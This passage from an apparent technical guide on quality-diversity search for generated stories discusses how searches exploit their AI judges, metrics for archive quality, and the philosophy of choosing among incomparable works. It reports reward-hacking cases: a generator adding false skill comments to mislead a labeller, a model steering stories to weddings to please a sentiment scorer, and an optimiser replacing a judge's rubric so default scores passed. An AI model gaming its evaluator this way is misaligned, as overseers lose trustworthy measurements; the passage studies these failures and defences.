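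Random error changes each time the judge scores a story, so averaging repeated scores reduces it. With 16 independent scores per story, the error falls to a quarter, and the inflation with 100 cells falls from 1.9 points to about 0.5. Averaging doesn't reduce systematic error, because a judge that overrates stories with weddings will overrate them in all 16 scores.

Rewrites can also inherit systematic error. If a story scored well by luck, a rewrite of it will probably score lower, but it may well keep the wedding that the judge overrates. The search can then add more features that the judge overrates, so the error grows from one generation to the next.

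In the poetry experiment in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, GPT-4's repeated ratings of the same poem varied by no more than one point out of ten. The ratings therefore had little random error, but a consistent judge may still have a large systematic error.

### Images that only a classifier recognised

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) describes the best-known example of a search exploiting its judge. The researchers used MAP-Elites with 1,000 cells, one for each kind of object that the image classifier AlexNet could recognise. An image's score in a cell was AlexNet's confidence that the image showed that cell's object. Small networks generated the images, as on Picbreeder, so the search could in principle produce recognisable pictures, and the researchers had hoped it would.

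After 5,000 generations, the median confidence was 88%, similar to that for real photographs. Many images reached 99.99%, although people could not recognise the objects in them. The image labelled a starfish had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the one labelled a baseball had red stitching on a white background.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that because AlexNet had learned to tell kinds of object apart, an image could fool it with only the features that distinguish one kind from the others, without showing a whole object. Repeating a feature often raised AlexNet's confidence slightly. A language model that sorts stories into horror and romance may be fooled in the same way by a story that has a few screams and some fog but no horror plot.

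When the search altered pixels directly instead of using small networks to generate images, the judge's median confidence was only 22% after 20,000 generations. In this experiment, the small networks were better both at making regular, structured pictures and at fooling the judge.

Some images from the same search did resemble their targets, including a bagel, a strawberry and a chain-link fence. The researchers entered images in a selective competition at the University of Wyoming Art Museum, which accepted and displayed them. Lehman, Risi and Clune report in *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines* that the work also won an award. They use the name "Innovation Engine" for this combination of a search that collects varied works and a trained network that recognises them.

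The award is evidence that the archive contained images people valued. It is weaker evidence that AlexNet's confidence identified those images, because people chose which ones to enter. An image can also be an attractive pattern without looking like a starfish. If the editor wants striking pictures rather than recognisable objects, confidence measures the wrong quality, even when the classifier labels the image correctly.

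However, Lehman and colleagues evolved 3D objects in the same way and found, in a user study, that the classifier's confidence was linked to how well people recognised the objects. A judge's scores can be informative overall even if some of the highest go to works that benefit from its mistakes.

### High scores for text

QDAIF's judge shows a similar problem with writing. In the human study of 140 texts, people generally gave higher ratings to texts that the judge scored higher, but this relation disappeared for scores between 0.995 and 1. The researchers suspect that some texts used wording that the judge overrated.

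A less worrying explanation is that the judge couldn't distinguish between texts it rated as almost certainly good. The human ratings were also noisy, as two people's marks for the same text differed by 0.9 on average on a five-point scale. Either way, the disagreement occurs at the scores where the search makes its last decisions, because once an elite scores 0.995, only a text with a higher score can replace it.

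A cruder judge, based on vector similarity, did much worse. For opinion pieces about eating vegetables, the researchers scored each text by how close its vector was to that of the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". The highest-scoring texts ended up very similar to the phrase itself. Across four versions of the search, people gave the results an average mark of 1.9 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when a language model answered questions about the texts. The vectors also determined the descriptors, so the quality score may not explain the whole difference.

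### Errors in the labels

Wrong labels can fill a cell with works that don't belong there, and cells for rare kinds are the most vulnerable. Suppose 20 of 2,000 stories are westerns. The judge recognises all 20 but also labels 2% of the other stories as westerns. The western cell then receives 20 real westerns and about 40 mislabelled stories, even though the judge labels about 98% of all the stories correctly. If the generator never wrote a western, a mislabelled story would almost certainly hold the cell, and the archive would look more varied than it was.

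QDAIF's labels agreed with people's 73% of the time overall, but 95% of the time when two people agreed that a text belonged to one of the two named kinds, such as romance or horror. Most of the disagreement was therefore about texts that people also found ambiguous. Giving the judge examples of correct labels didn't help. On the stories sorted from romance to horror, agreement was 80% without examples and 57% with eight.

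Search can also make labels less reliable than they were in an initial check. *ACES* (2023) describes a system that generates programming puzzles and sorts them by the skills they require. On 60 puzzles, 71% of the labels a language model assigned matched human tags, and the model found 75% of the human tags.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems found unexpected solutions, describes a test run of this system that started with only three puzzles. The generator began adding comments that listed skills the code didn't use. The labelling model repeated those claims, so most of the cells filled with simple, unrelated programs. The researchers fixed this by showing the labelling model the code without the comments.

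A story can mislead a judge in the same way if its title falsely calls it a tragic western. An editor can hide titles and introductions from the judge, but a narrator who keeps calling an ordinary dinner a tragedy is harder to deal with.

The judge's labels for the same work may also vary at random. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) notes that MAP-Elites favours candidates whose descriptors change from one measurement to the next, because such candidates can easily take several cells. If the judge calls an ambiguous story a romance on one reading and horror on another, near-copies of it could fill both the romance and horror cells.

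### Whether variety limits exploitation

Separate cells can confine a trick only if the descriptors distinguish the works that use it. Dharna and colleagues recount how a team at OpenAI trained a language model too strongly on a score for positive sentiment. The model then steered stories towards wedding parties however they began, apparently because the scoring model classified weddings as positive with especially high confidence.

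An archive with the story's setting as an axis would limit wedding stories to the wedding cells. If genre were the only axis, the best-scoring horror story, western and comedy could all end in a wedding. Rewriting a story in another genre might also keep the wedding.

An archive can also collect different ways to fool the judge. In one run of the fooling-image experiment, the classifier labeled images of one type as three kinds of lizard and images of another type as three kinds of small, fluffy dog. Other runs found different images for the same animals. Nguyen and colleagues report that searching for one kind of object at a time gave the same overall result, so the archive neither caused nor prevented the fooling.

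An editor who prints the whole archive is more likely to publish works that fooled the judge than one who reads it and keeps the good works. Reading many elites side by side also makes a shared trick easier to notice. A wedding at the end of a single story looks like the author's choice, but finding the same ending in ten stories from ten genres suggests that the judge overrates it.

### Scoring the elites again

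The simplest protection against lucky scores is to keep rechecking the works that received them. Flageat and Cully compared ways of doing this on four simulated robot tasks with random noise. To estimate an archive's true quality, they measured each elite 512 more times and used the medians to place the elites in a new, "corrected" archive. The QD-score loss is the share of the original QD-score that disappears after this correction. If the score falls from 800 to 600, the loss is 25%.

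In *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023) call archives full of wrongly measured works "illusory". Ordinary MAP-Elites had the highest loss on nearly every task. On one walking task, its corrected QD-score was lower than that of a method that only generated random candidates and kept the apparent best in each cell.

Flageat and Cully tested several remedies, with the same number of measurements per generation for each:

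- Measuring every new candidate several times worked surprisingly badly. The researchers think it rejected unreliable early candidates that could have led to better ones.
- Measuring the whole archive again in each generation and updating each elite's average score worked best on the hardest task. This method also stores runners-up, so another candidate can take over when an elite's score falls.
- A method called Deep-Grid was the best choice on the other three tasks. It keeps several candidates in each cell and lets any newcomer replace one of them, whatever its score, so no lucky candidate is safe for long.

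For stories, re-scoring the elites is probably the easiest of these to adopt. Suppose a search writes 2,000 stories in 20 batches and re-scores 100 elites after each batch. This adds 2,000 calls to the judge, and an elite that survives ten batches has eleven scores. Giving every new story eleven scores would add 20,000 calls.

A median protects against an occasional outlier better than an average does. If a story scores 6, 6, 7, 7 and 10 in five readings, the average is 7.2 and the median is 7. Neither corrects the error if all five scores are too high.

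When the archive stores prompts instead of finished texts, one prompt can produce a good story and then a bad one. Guo and colleagues therefore periodically rescore the elites in their archive of soft prompts. Another approach, ARIA from Grillotti and colleagues, adjusts elites after the search so that they perform better and land in their intended cells more reliably. It improved both quality and coverage by at least 50%, but only in tests on a mathematical task and simulated robots. ARIA could suit prompts made of numbers, but not finished stories, because they have no such variation to remove.

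### Defences against systematic error

In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two works instead of scoring each one. Dharna and colleagues report another case in which an archive filled up with entries that misled its reward model, and switching to pairwise comparison made the search more resistant to this. The method suits MAP-Elites, which only has to decide whether a new work beats one elite. It might also help near QDAIF's ceiling, where two stories with almost the same score may still differ clearly when read together. But Dharna and colleagues give no figures, and a judge biased toward weddings may favor them in comparisons too.

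Using several judges helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.5, averaging three judges' scores reduces the inflation in the top score among 20 equally good stories from 1.9 standard deviations to 1.5. Adding more such judges would never bring it below 1.3.

Nguyen and colleagues tried scoring images by the average confidence of three image classifiers. The search still found fooling images for 231 of the 1,000 kinds of object, each with an average confidence of at least 90%. An average that high requires at least 70% from each classifier, so the three shared many mistakes. Two of them had very similar designs, so a more varied set might have been harder to fool.

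Lehman and colleagues showed one classifier six views of each 3D object and multiplied its confidence scores. If the classifier is 90% confident in five views and 10% confident in the sixth, the average is 77% but the product is 6%. An editor could ask separate questions about a story's plot, characters and prose, and multiply the scores so that a high mark on one can't hide a very low mark on another. Multiplication worked better in preliminary tests on the 3D objects, but all six scores came from the same network and could share its mistakes.

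Training the judge on works that fooled it had mixed results. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the search still found new fooling images after 15 rounds. For a classifier of photographs, one round reduced the median confidence from 88% to 12%. But the new classifier also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images in its category for fooling images. It had partly learned to detect how the images were made, so it would also reject many good pictures.

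Rewriting the judge's instructions may not help much either. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes months of using language models to improve prompts for contract review and code assessment. Over six rounds of rewriting the code judge's instructions, the gains levelled off, and the only reliable improvement came from constraining the order of the judge's output.

In one early test, the optimiser replaced the judge's whole scoring guide with placeholder text. The judge stopped giving ratings, so the software filled in 3 out of 5 every time. These default ratings were closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real ones had been, with an average error of 0.92 instead of 0.96, and the system accepted the change.

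Wahi concludes that fixed mechanical checks should be able to overrule the judge. Wahi's report doesn't cover creative writing, but similar checks could reject stories that have missing scores, are the wrong length, nearly duplicate other stories or copy passages from the judge's instructions. Wahi also plants test cases that no honest system can pass, so that a perfect score reveals cheating. An editor could adapt this by occasionally giving the judge a bad story that includes praise for itself. These checks catch only the tricks that somebody has thought of.

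### A fresh judge, or people, at the end

A judge that took no part in the search can catch mistakes specific to the original judge. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images for one classifier, then showed them to another with the same design but different starting weights. The two gave the same label about 64% of the time. When they agreed, the original classifier was more confident in 97% of cases, as expected if the search had selected for its errors. With a different design, agreement fell to about 20%. A fresh judge should therefore be a different model, since giving the old one a new prompt may leave most of its mistakes in place.

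The new judge is an independent check only until its scores influence the search. An editor who reruns the search whenever the new judge gives low scores, and keeps the run it scores highest, is also selecting for that judge's errors.

People can catch tricks that every available model misses. At two minutes each, reading 100 short stories takes a little over three hours. One reader isn't enough for close decisions, because the two people who rated each QDAIF text differed by two points on 15% of the texts and by three on another 5%. But one reader can still spot obvious nonsense or a western with nothing western in it.

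If people wait until the end to remove a work that fooled the judge, its cell will be left empty unless the search has kept runners-up, such as the five highest scorers in each cell. Reading ten elites after every few hundred stories is better still, because an editor who notices the weddings early can correct the judge and re-score the archive before the search uses most of its budget writing more of them.

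## Measuring the quality of a set

Checking the elites one by one shows which stories deserve their places in the archive. An editor may also want to know whether the whole archive is better than one from another method, or than a set of stories requested directly. The usual measures reduce each set to a single number, as a scalar score does for individual works, so the choice of measure affects which set ranks higher.

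### Five measures on the six stories

Suppose the archive has cells for horror, romance, comedy, western and science fiction, and the quality score is originality plus coherence. None of the six stories is science fiction.

The archive A, B, C, D fills four of the five cells, so its coverage is 4/5. Its QD-score, the sum of the elites' scores, is 11 + 11 + 10 + 8 = 40.

Hypervolume ignores genre and measures the area containing every pair of marks that at least one story equals or beats. The area starts at a floor, also called the reference point, which here is (0, 0). B sets the area's height for originality from 0 to 2, C from 2 to 5, and A from 5 to 9, so the area is 2 × 9 + 3 × 5 + 4 × 2 = 41.

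The Vendi score estimates how many completely different works a set is worth. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start with a table of similarities between the works, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. They divide the table by the number of works, n, and find its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which sum to 1. Then

Vendi score = exp(−(λ₁ ln λ₁ + … + λₙ ln λₙ)).

For two works with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The score is 2 if s is 0, 1.75 if s is 0.5, and 1 if s is 1. If we count stories as identical within a genre and completely different across genres, the nonzero eigenvalues are the genres' shares of the set. The set of A, E and C contains two horror stories and a comedy, so its nonzero eigenvalues are 2/3 and 1/3, and its score is 1.89.

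The covering radius measures how well a selection represents a larger pool. It is the largest distance between any work in the pool and the selected work nearest to it, so a smaller radius is better. The table uses the six stories as the pool and the straight-line distance between their marks.

| Set | Coverage | QD-score | Hypervolume | Vendi score | Covering radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 4/5 | 40 | 41 | 4 | 1.41 |
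| A, B, C | 3/5 | 32 | 41 | 3 | 1.41 |
| All six | 4/5 | 40 | 41 | 3.78 | 0 |
| A, E, C (top three by weighted score) | 2/5 | 21 | 33 | 1.89 | 5 |
| D, E, F | 3/5 | 26 | 24 | 3 | 1.41 |

Dropping D lowers the QD-score by 8 points but leaves the hypervolume unchanged, because C already beats every pair of marks that D beats. The QD-score is therefore more useful to an anthology editor who needs a western, and hypervolume is more useful to a reader who doesn't care about genre.

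The three dominated stories, D, E and F, match A, B and C on coverage, Vendi score and covering radius. Those measures don't measure quality, and Friedman and Dieng say that the Vendi score needs to be paired with a metric that does. The Vendi score can also fall when a set grows. Adding E and F to the archive lowers it from 4 to 3.78 because the genres are no longer equally common.

The covering radius depends entirely on the work in the pool that is farthest from the selected set, so if the pool contains one page of gibberish, the easiest way to shrink the radius may be to select the gibberish. The radius also changes meaning when the pool isn't fixed. In the Picbreeder replication, for example, a larger radius meant a more varied archive.

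### How the cells change the QD-score

The same six stories can have very different QD-scores depending on how the cells are defined. Splitting horror into ghost stories and slasher stories raises the score from 40 to 49 if A and E fall into different cells. Putting comedies and westerns in one cell instead lowers it to 32. A single cell for all six stories gives 11, and a separate cell for each gives 58. Anyone comparing two methods therefore has to fix the cells before seeing the results.

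The zero point of the quality score can also change which set has the higher QD-score. Three stories with scores of 11 have a QD-score of 33, and four stories with scores of 8 have 32. If the judge adds two points to every story, the totals become 39 and 40, so the second set now scores higher. The extra points don't change the ranking of any two stories, but they make filling a cell worth more. *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) rescales each score by subtracting the lowest score and dividing by the range. For a comparison between archives, the lowest score and the range should come from the judge's scale. If they come from each archive separately, the worst elite in each archive always adds zero to the total, however good it is.

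A high QD-score can also come from a lot of poor work. Eight stories that score 5 each total 40, the same as A, B, C and D combined. Reporting coverage and the average score per elite alongside the total shows the difference.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, do without cells. They treat each work as a lamp whose brightness is its quality and whose light fades with distance in descriptor space. The value at any point b is the brightest light reaching it:

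v(b) = the largest value, over all works, of quality × exp(−distance² / 2σ²).

The set's score is the total of v over the whole space. If dialogue share is the only axis and σ is 10 percentage points, a story with quality 10 and 20% dialogue contributes 10 at 20% and about 6.1 at 30%. This removes the sudden jump at a cell boundary, but someone still has to choose σ, which determines how different two stories must be before both count in full.

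For archives that keep a front in every cell, *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* sums the cells' hypervolumes. The archive A, B, C, D gets 18 + 18 + 25 + 16 = 77, and this time D adds 16. But this total depends on both the cells and the reference point.

### Reference points and scales

Hypervolume is popular because a set of marks that dominates another has the larger hypervolume, provided the floor lies below all the marks. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, note that only measures built on hypervolume guarantee this. When neither set dominates the other, which set scores higher may depend on the floor, as the table shows.

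| Reference point | Loss if A goes | Loss if B goes | Loss if C goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| (0, 0) | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 9 |

A low floor favours extreme works, and a high one favours compromises. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) sets the floor on each axis below the front's lowest mark by a tenth of the front's range. For A, B and C, the floor is 2 − 0.7 = 1.3 on both axes, which makes C worth more than three times as much as A. Setting a separate floor from each method's own front would make the methods' scores incomparable, so the comparison needs one floor for all of them.

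Multiplying every originality mark by ten multiplies every hypervolume from (0, 0) by ten and changes no ranking of sets. Stretching the scale unevenly can change rankings. The sets {A, C} and {B, C} both have a hypervolume of 33, but if the judge squares the originality marks, the hypervolumes become 237 and 141. A large gap in hypervolume may therefore come only from how the judge spaces the marks.

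### What an embedding notices

The Vendi score is computed from the similarities between works, without dividing them into cells. For text, these similarities usually come from embeddings, the vectors that a neural network assigns to each work. If the network responds mainly to style, ten versions of one plot in ten styles will get a high diversity score.

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures of this kind. They built series of five datasets in which only one thing increased: the number of topics, how evenly the texts were spread over them, or how unrelated the topics were. A good measure should rank the five from least to most diverse. Six measures did well on all three tests with artificial data, but none did with sentences from Wikipedia. As expected, measures that used a style embedding failed to detect differences in topic.

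Some measures consistently outperformed the average distance between texts, which is probably the most common measure. This may be partly because average distance levels off as more kinds of text are added, as DARLING's diversity score does. The Vendi score instead doubles when the number of equally common, completely different kinds doubles. Su and colleagues recommend Graph Entropy, which first links the texts into a network, as the best single choice, followed by the Vendi score. The results also varied with the embedding. Average distance detected extra topics poorly with one embedding and reasonably well with another. The study used single sentences, so its ranking may not hold for whole stories.

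An embedding-based measure can also reward differences that no reader wants. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports that, without the penalty for mixing languages, quality fell in some cases because the model exploited the diversity reward by mixing them. A simple check is to change only a story's names and wording, then see how far apart the measure places the two versions.

### Counting distinct answers with NoveltyBench

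*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) defines difference by usefulness to the reader instead of by a distance measure. It counts two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. For example, two stories with the same plot and different character names count as one.

The researchers labelled 1,000 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on them. The classifier sorts a model's answers into groups by comparing each new answer with a random member of every existing group. The number of groups is the number of distinct answers.

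A second measure, utility, adds quality. It assumes that after each answer the user asks for another with probability p, which the researchers set to 0.8. If uᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, and nᵢ is 1 when the answer is new and 0 when it repeats an earlier one, then

utility = (n₁u₁ + p n₂u₂ + … + pᵏ⁻¹nₖuₖ) / (1 + p + … + pᵏ⁻¹).

Suppose a model writes a ghost story with a quality of 8, then a better version of it with a quality of 9, then a western with a quality of 6. The utility is (8 + 0 + 0.64 × 6)/2.44 = 4.85. If the better version comes first, the utility is 5.26. An archive would keep the better version in either order, so utility suits someone reading answers as they arrive more than someone choosing from a finished set.

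A model can give many distinct answers and still have low utility. Among 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, Llama-3.2-1B gave the highest number of distinct answers, 6.74 out of ten, but its utility was only 2.81. Gemma-2-2B gave fewer, 5.66, but had the highest utility, 4.63. Newer models may score differently.

The classifier agreed with people on 79% of test pairs, and sorting ten answers takes many such decisions. If it were wrong a fifth of the time at random, it would count ten versions of one story as about two distinct answers, and ten completely different stories as about 5.5. The real errors must be less random, since one model averaged 6.74 distinct answers, but small differences in the count still deserve little weight.

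### Two fronts from 2026

Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, used hypervolume to test a method of strengthening the language-model weights that matter more for prompts like "Surprise me" than for prompts like "Be precise". In a study with 720 people across two tasks, participants rated the models' unusual uses for everyday objects on originality, surprise and utility. The method raised originality and surprise but lowered utility, so the researchers compared hypervolumes over all three ratings. The changed models' hypervolume was 15.2% larger, but a gap at least that large would occur about 18% of the time if the method made no difference (p = 0.18), so the result is weak evidence of a better trade-off.

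Using both originality and surprise as axes also favors the method. Suppose a response gains 10% on each and loses 10% of its utility. Measured from a floor of zero, its volume is multiplied by 1.1 × 1.1 × 0.9 = 1.089, an improvement. Without the surprise axis, the factor is 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, a slight loss. If people mean nearly the same thing by "original" and "surprising", hypervolume counts one gain twice.

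The other study, *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), measures how much of the Pareto front different methods supply. The researchers trained a model to write a short hint for each request, which a second, unchanged model reads before answering. They compared this method with DARLING and with DGRPO, which multiplies an answer's quality by its average distance from the other answers. With each method, they generated 64 answers to each of 100 NoveltyBench requests. They plotted every answer by quality and by deviation, meaning its distance from the closest of 64 ordinary answers. The table shows each method's share of the front, averaged over the requests.

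| Method | Trained without a deviation reward | Trained with one |
|---|---|---|
| Creative priming | 72.6% | 45.3% |
| DGRPO | 19.1% | 32.2% |
| DARLING | 8.1% | 22.5% |
| Original model | 0.2% | 0.0% |

These shares depend on which methods are compared, and adding a strong new method would lower them all. The original model had little chance of scoring well, because its ordinary answers are the baseline from which deviation is measured.

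A share also counts the works on the front regardless of how much they add. Suppose one method writes A and two rewrites of it, P (8, 3) and Q (7, 4), and another writes B and C. All five are on the front, so the first method has a 60% share, yet both sets have a hypervolume of 33. A method can therefore get a larger share with three similar horror stories than with two stories that have little in common.

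Albalak and colleagues also counted distinct answers after removing those with low quality or deviation, which is more useful to an editor. Without a deviation reward, creative priming and DGRPO had similar counts before this step (39.5 and 37.1) but not after it (16.1 and 6.0). With the reward, creative priming led DARLING by 22.8 to 16.4. The result is more convincing because the evaluation used a different quality judge and a different embedding from those used in training. But the quality scores come from a language model, and creative priming writes a hint with each answer, so generating 64 answers takes more computation than with the other methods.

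### A fair comparison between methods

MAP-Elites should get a higher QD-score than a search for one best story because, according to Flageat and Cully, it aims to maximise that score. A search for one best story doesn't need to keep its best western. Suppose both methods produce the same six stories. MAP-Elites returns A, B, C and D and scores 40, while the other search returns only A and scores 11.

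Sorting everything that each method wrote into the same cells fixes this and gives both searches 40. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) does something similar for methods without an archive, but sorts only the works that a method still holds at each measurement. For stories, which take almost no space to store, counting every finished draft is fairer.

Sorting removes only part of the advantage, because MAP-Elites also used those cells to choose parents. If the editor wants a story for each cell, that is a legitimate strength, but the comparison should then also include a list of direct requests for each kind of story. To check whether the stories vary in other ways, the editor can sort both sets again on an axis that neither method used, such as the setting or the type of narrator.

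When methods are compared on equal budgets, the budget should include every model call, including those for hints, failed drafts and judging. Flageat and Cully make the same point about repeated measurements. With 1,024 measurements per generation, a method that measures each candidate once can try 1,024 candidates, but one that measures each candidate eight times can try only 128. Each method should also get a fair amount of tuning. Lin and colleagues tuned the main settings of the competing algorithms on two of their three benchmarks and gave them at least as many evaluations as their own method.

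After the search, a judge that wasn't used in it should score and label the works again, since each method may have exploited its own judge. The new judge should see the works in random order, without knowing which method produced them.

People should then compare whole sets. The human QD-score for QDAIF came from marks for single texts, which can't show that all five stories in a set end the same way. In a better test, readers see two sets of equal size, picked by the same rule, and say separately which is more varied and which they would rather have. Reading two sets of five takes 20 minutes at two minutes per story, so 30 comparisons take ten hours.

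Finally, the editor needs several runs of each method, preferably on several briefs. The 100 stories in one archive may descend from a single lucky draft, so they don't count as 100 independent results. Flageat and Cully ran each method ten times per setting and compared the runs with a rank test. Three runs per method are too few for such a test, because even if every run of one method beats every run of the other, the two-sided p-value is 0.1. With five runs per method, the same result gives a p-value of 0.008.

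## Picking one work from the set

An editor with the whole front, stories A, B and C, may have room for only one. The editor can print A without returning to a scalar score, because the choice requires only that printing A isn't a mistake. A score that ranked A first would also imply that printing B would be a mistake. Without that ranking, another editor can choose B from the same archive without contradicting the first.

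### What justifies the choice

The simplest account is Sen's rule, which lets the editor print any unbeaten story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view maximization and contrasts it with optimization, under which a choice is justified only if it is at least as good as every alternative. If A and B can't be ranked, choosing either one is justified under maximization but not under optimization.

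Chang (2012), in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, argues that some positive comparison between the options has to determine which choice is justified. On this view "not worse" is too weak, because it is also true of two things that can't be compared at all. The editor may print either A or B if they are on a par, but there is no rational basis for choosing between them if they are incomparable. This difference matters to an editor who has to defend the choice, although it didn't matter during the search.

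Neither view explains how the editor, who could reasonably print either story, settles on A. In *Incommensurability and agency*, Raz (1999) argues that reasons normally rule out the bad options and leave several acceptable ones, and that the person then uses the will to choose among those without needing a further reason. Chang thinks people can also use the will to create a reason they didn't have before, by committing to some feature of an option. An editor who decides that the magazine stands for strange stories now has a reason to print A, without having discovered that A was better all along. Another editor could just as well commit to careful plotting and have an equally good reason to print B.

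Elson, in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, doubts that willing something can create a reason. A promise creates one by changing the facts, since there is now a promise to keep, but a private act of will changes much less. Part of Chang's evidence is that people sensibly keep deliberating after concluding that neither option is better. Elson replies that they also do this when one option looks best. For example, he kept comparing travel insurance policies after finding the one he eventually bought, partly for reassurance. This seems a fair objection, but an editor's commitment can also create a reason by changing the facts, as a promise does, because readers expect strange stories once the magazine has announced that it prints them.

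The editor could also choose between them by tossing a coin. *Selecting people randomly* (Broome, 1984) asks when fairness requires a random choice between candidates for something that can't go to all of them. If two writers submitted A and B, each may have a claim to the fee, and a toss treats their claims equally. If one language model wrote both stories, fairness gives no reason to toss a coin, because it is owed to people rather than stories. A toss would still be quick, but the editor could equally well just take one, which philosophers call picking. *The Concept of Picking* (Stone) distinguishes picking from a formal lottery and argues that it needs a different justification from choosing for reasons, but can be just as desirable.

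Picking at random is more useful when many people each get one work. If a website picks a story from the front at random for each of 3,000 readers, A, B and C will each get about 1,000 readers. An editor who picked one story would give it to all 3,000.

### How a series of choices can end badly

Suppose the editor plans to print A+, the repaired version of A, with marks of (9, 3). Then B arrives. The editor has no preference between A+ and B, and swaps A+ for B. Later somebody offers the unrepaired A, with marks of (9, 2). The editor has no preference between A and B either, and swaps B for A. Each swap seemed permissible, but the magazine will now print A when it could have printed A+.

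The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) retells a more serious example from Broome. God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac on a mountain. If obeying God and saving Isaac can't be ranked, Abraham may set out, and he may turn back at the foot of the mountain. But turning back is worse than never having left, because he has already damaged Isaac's trust. An editor who pays to illustrate one story and then prints another has a smaller version of this problem.

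If the editor tosses a coin at each of the two offers, they still end up with A a quarter of the time. *Randomization vs. Selection* shows that systematic random choice between options that can't be compared may lead to a chain of losses, and that deliberate selection can avoid them. Random choice between equally good options doesn't lead to such losses. If A+ and B were equally good, B would be better than A, so the editor would refuse Friday's offer.

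*There are no coherence theorems* proposes preventing the loss by never choosing an option you consider worse than one you have already turned down. The editor, having given up A+, may keep B but not take A. This doesn't go against any preference, because the editor had none between A and B.

The guarantee that the rule never conflicts with a preference assumes that preferences are transitive and that the chooser knows which offers are coming and plans ahead. An unexpected change can leave the chooser with no option the rule allows. If B's author withdraws it and only A and E remain, the rule forbids both because they are worse than A+. The sensible choice is then A, the better of the two.

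The main objection is that the rule makes a choice depend on earlier choices. Suppose one editor gave up A+ for B, and another gave up B+, a slightly improved B, for A. Both now have to choose between A and B. Under the rule, the first must keep B and the second must keep A, although they are choosing between the same two stories.

*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* regards this as a sunk-cost fallacy. It holds that only the options still available should affect a choice, and that one series of choices can be less rational than another only if it contains a less rational choice. It therefore accepts that an editor who ends up with A has been no less rational than one who kept A+.

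In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson agrees that past refusals shouldn't matter, but he thinks ending up with A is irrational, so he considers the first swap the mistake. An editor who knew A would be offered later should have kept A+, because swapping couldn't lead to a story the editor preferred and could lead to a worse one. Gustafsson then constructs a longer series of offers in which people who are cautious in this way exchange what they have for a worse version of it. He concludes that rational preferences must rank every pair of options, with ties allowed.

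That conclusion depends on the premise that past refusals are irrelevant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome holds that someone who chooses B over A+ has also decided against anything worse than A+, including A. The editor can still change course by disowning the earlier decision, and is in a puzzling position only when endorsing both decisions. Because the earlier decision was partly about A, the editor has good reason to take it into account.

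An archive makes the dispute matter much less in practice. If the editor has stored A+, she chooses on Friday among A+, A and B, and can reject A because A+ is better, without considering the past. The rule is needed only for things that nobody can store, such as an expired offer or money already spent.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* raises the further worry that rules of this kind might exclude more and more options until the chooser behaves as if everything were ranked. The effect here is small. Going by the marks alone, giving up A+ excludes A and E but leaves the other four stories available.

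### Getting from a hundred works to one

Before showing a set to someone who wants a single work, it helps to remove the works that others in the set clearly beat. These works take time to read and can influence the choice. *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (Gerasimou, 2012) models a person who chooses an option only if nothing beats it and it beats something else. Offered only A and B, this person puts off choosing. If E is added, and A beats it but B doesn't, the person chooses A, although adding E gives no evidence that A is better than B. An editor who cares about genre should remove only works that are beaten by another in the same genre, or D will disappear again.

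A few well-spaced examples can then represent the rest. The usual procedure starts with one work and repeatedly adds the work farthest from those already chosen. The weak works have to be removed first here too. Measured by their marks, A, B, E and F are all 5 points from C, so if the procedure starts with C, it could pick the weak works E and F instead of A and B.

With 100 stories in ten groups of ten, a reader could try one from each group, then read the other nine in their favourite group. That makes 19 stories, or 38 minutes at two minutes each, instead of 200 minutes for the whole archive. A dull example could put the reader off a good group, so a patient reader should explore two groups.

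Interactive narrowing is a series of choices, so the swapping problem can return. A safe method is to keep a current favourite and replace it only with a story the reader prefers. If preferences are transitive, the reader won't prefer any rejected story to the final favourite, because they would then also have preferred it to the earlier favourite it was compared with, and would have chosen it. But this method gives the first story an advantage. A reader with no preference among A, B and C will finish with whichever came first, so a product should vary the starting story.

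#### Knee points

Some fronts have a knee, a work that stands out as a compromise because a small gain beyond it on one axis requires a large loss on the other. If four works score (9, 2), (8, 7), (6, 8) and (2, 9) for originality and coherence, the second is the knee. Moving from the first work to the second loses one point of originality and gains five of coherence, but moving from the second to the third loses two points of originality and gains only one of coherence.

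One way to find a knee is to draw a straight line between the two ends of the front and pick the work farthest outside it. That work also has the highest weighted sum when the weights match the slope of the line, so this method goes back to a single scalar score, with weights that come from the ends of the front instead of the editor. In this example the weights are equal, and (8, 7) has the highest total, 15.

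There is also no knee where the choice is hardest. A, B and C have none because C sits in a dent in the front. Taking the square roots of the marks removes the dent and makes C a slight knee. A pronounced knee is therefore a reasonable default, but a slight one may only reflect how the judge spaces the marks.

#### Learning what one reader likes

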